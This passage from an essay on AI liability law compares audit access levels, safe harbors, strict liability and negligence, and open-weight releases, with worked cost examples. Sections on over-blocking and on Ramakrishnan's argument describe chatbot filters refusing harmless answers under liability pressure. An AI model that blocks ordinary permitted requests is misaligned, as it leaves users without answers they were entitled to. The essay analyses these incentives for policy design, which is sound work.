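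| 2 | Months | Samples of logs, part of the data and records of computing use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | The data and detailed logs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, with records that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor at level 1 can switch a model's safety classifiers on and off, which would show how much they contribute. But a safe harbor that depends on training needs at least level 2, where the auditor can remove every safeguard, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one in use. Level 2 can catch careless work and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In the invented example, a $1 million audit would raise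 the cost of doing both to $13.5 million, still well below $22 million.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls for developers to document their safety practices throughout development, not just at release, and to disclose them to an independent auditor.

Companies could also game an audit by choosing a lenient auditor. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes a plan by Dean Ball, a policy analyst, in which a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could volunteer for certification by one of these bodies, which would audit them about once a year. Certified developers would get a safe harbor from all tort liability for other people's misuse of their models.

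If several certification bodies competed for developers, the one with the easiest standards might attract the most. A certified developer would also save nothing on misuse claims by exceeding the standard. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball, suggest countering lenient auditing with standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and an official body to oversee the auditors.

### Smaller discounts and a price for over-blocking

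A legislature that can't measure results could offer a smaller reward. With a 30% discount for any company that has a good filter, the company in the example pays $16 million with the filter alone and $15.5 million with both the filter and the training, so it keeps the training. This design needs little checking, but it leaves almost no margin, because the company drops the training if it expects to pay for less than 95% of the harm it causes.

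Lawmakers could reduce over-blocking by making companies pay for it. The platform in the earlier example removes anything with more than about a 1% chance of being unlawful. If each wrongful block cost it $100 instead of $10, that cut-off would rise to 9%.

Such payments would be hard to apply to chatbots. A chatbot user may not know that a filter stopped an answer, whereas someone whose video disappears knows what is missing, and the EU Court of Justice's ruling on Poland's challenge requires a way to complain. Few chatbot users would go to court over one blocked answer anyway. Feng would limit copyright filters to obvious infringements, with human review where necessary. An auditor could measure how often the filter stops harmless answers, so that users wouldn't have to bring individual cases.

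### Full liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model bill, contains no safe harbor. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes, so they would pay however careful they had been. A catastrophe is at least 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The act would count deaths from one developer's models together over 12 months, so many separate cases could add up to a catastrophe. The developer could not shift this liability by contract to the businesses that deploy its models.

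Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only the company has the evidence about design and training. Illinois SB 3444 covers many of the same disasters but would give developers immunity for publishing documents, and OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

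Strict liability works like full liability in the invented example, where the company chooses both measures. But the model bill would leave copyright claims and most individual injuries to existing law. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, also favours strict liability, including for companies that host a model and people who use it. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this kind of liability to physical harm, not stolen data.

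In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan makes the most detailed case against strict liability and prefers negligence. One objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers. A developer that pays for every attack its model aids, but earns nothing from most of the attacks it prevents, will block too many useful answers.

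Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works poorly when a disaster would bankrupt the company. The table uses Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible $200 billion disaster. The last two columns follow from those figures.

| Safety program | Cost ($m) | Chance of disaster | Expected harm ($m) | Company's total cost, strict liability ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
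| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 205 |

The company chooses the basic program because it can't lose more than its $5 billion. Under negligence, it would escape liability if a court considered the advanced program careful enough, and it would then pay $50 million for that program instead of $60 million for the basic one, including expected liability. The incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, which Ramakrishnan also considers significant, is too weak on these numbers because that program costs $190 million more than the basic one and saves at most $50 million in expected liability. A company that could pay the whole $200 billion would choose the comprehensive program under strict liability, so compulsory insurance might help, but the model bill doesn't require it.

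Liability can also discourage companies from looking for dangers, because the results may help plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this worse. A safe harbor that required independent tests would encourage companies to look, since they couldn't qualify without the tests.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who supports strict liability, argues that negligence law can't cover the release of a model whose dangerous behaviour nobody knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have already said drug companies can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), Weil was answering a different critic, Kevin Frazier, who fears that liability rules that vary by state would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. The model bill partly meets that concern by covering only developers that use very large amounts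 of computing power. Weil and Ramakrishnan both co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Ramakrishnan wants government or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before harm occurs.

### Models that anyone can download

A filter condition can't bind people who download an open-weight model. Let $u$ be the share of the potential harm in the invented example that would come through copies without the filter. If the developer has done both measures, and users don't undo the training, residual harm is

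$$5(1-u) + 25u = 5 + 20u$$

million dollars. The model fails the $6 million test once $u$ exceeds 5%. A developer of open-weight models could pass such a test only with much better training, or if very few people removed the filter.

Testers would have to examine these models without filters, and again after fine-tuning meant to restore dangerous abilities. The fine-tuning experiments in *Deep Ignorance* offer a starting point.

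The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would make developers pay for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years after they release a model's parameters, including those caused by modified versions. But victims would still have to prove which model an attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that this is harder for a downloaded model than for one on the developer's own service, which can keep logs. Strict liability could therefore make open release, the riskier option, cheaper for the developer. Under negligence, a court could at least treat an unjustified open release as careless.

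Open release also has benefits that liability should not suppress, such as independent safety research and better tools for defending computer systems. Anderson's test would let a court weigh usefulness against the infringement a different design could have prevented, and it would apply to open-source developers who may now escape liability for their users' infringement. The court would have to make that comparison for the training and the decision to release. An expiry date is much less useful for open releases, because a developer that loses its protection still can't recall the copies.
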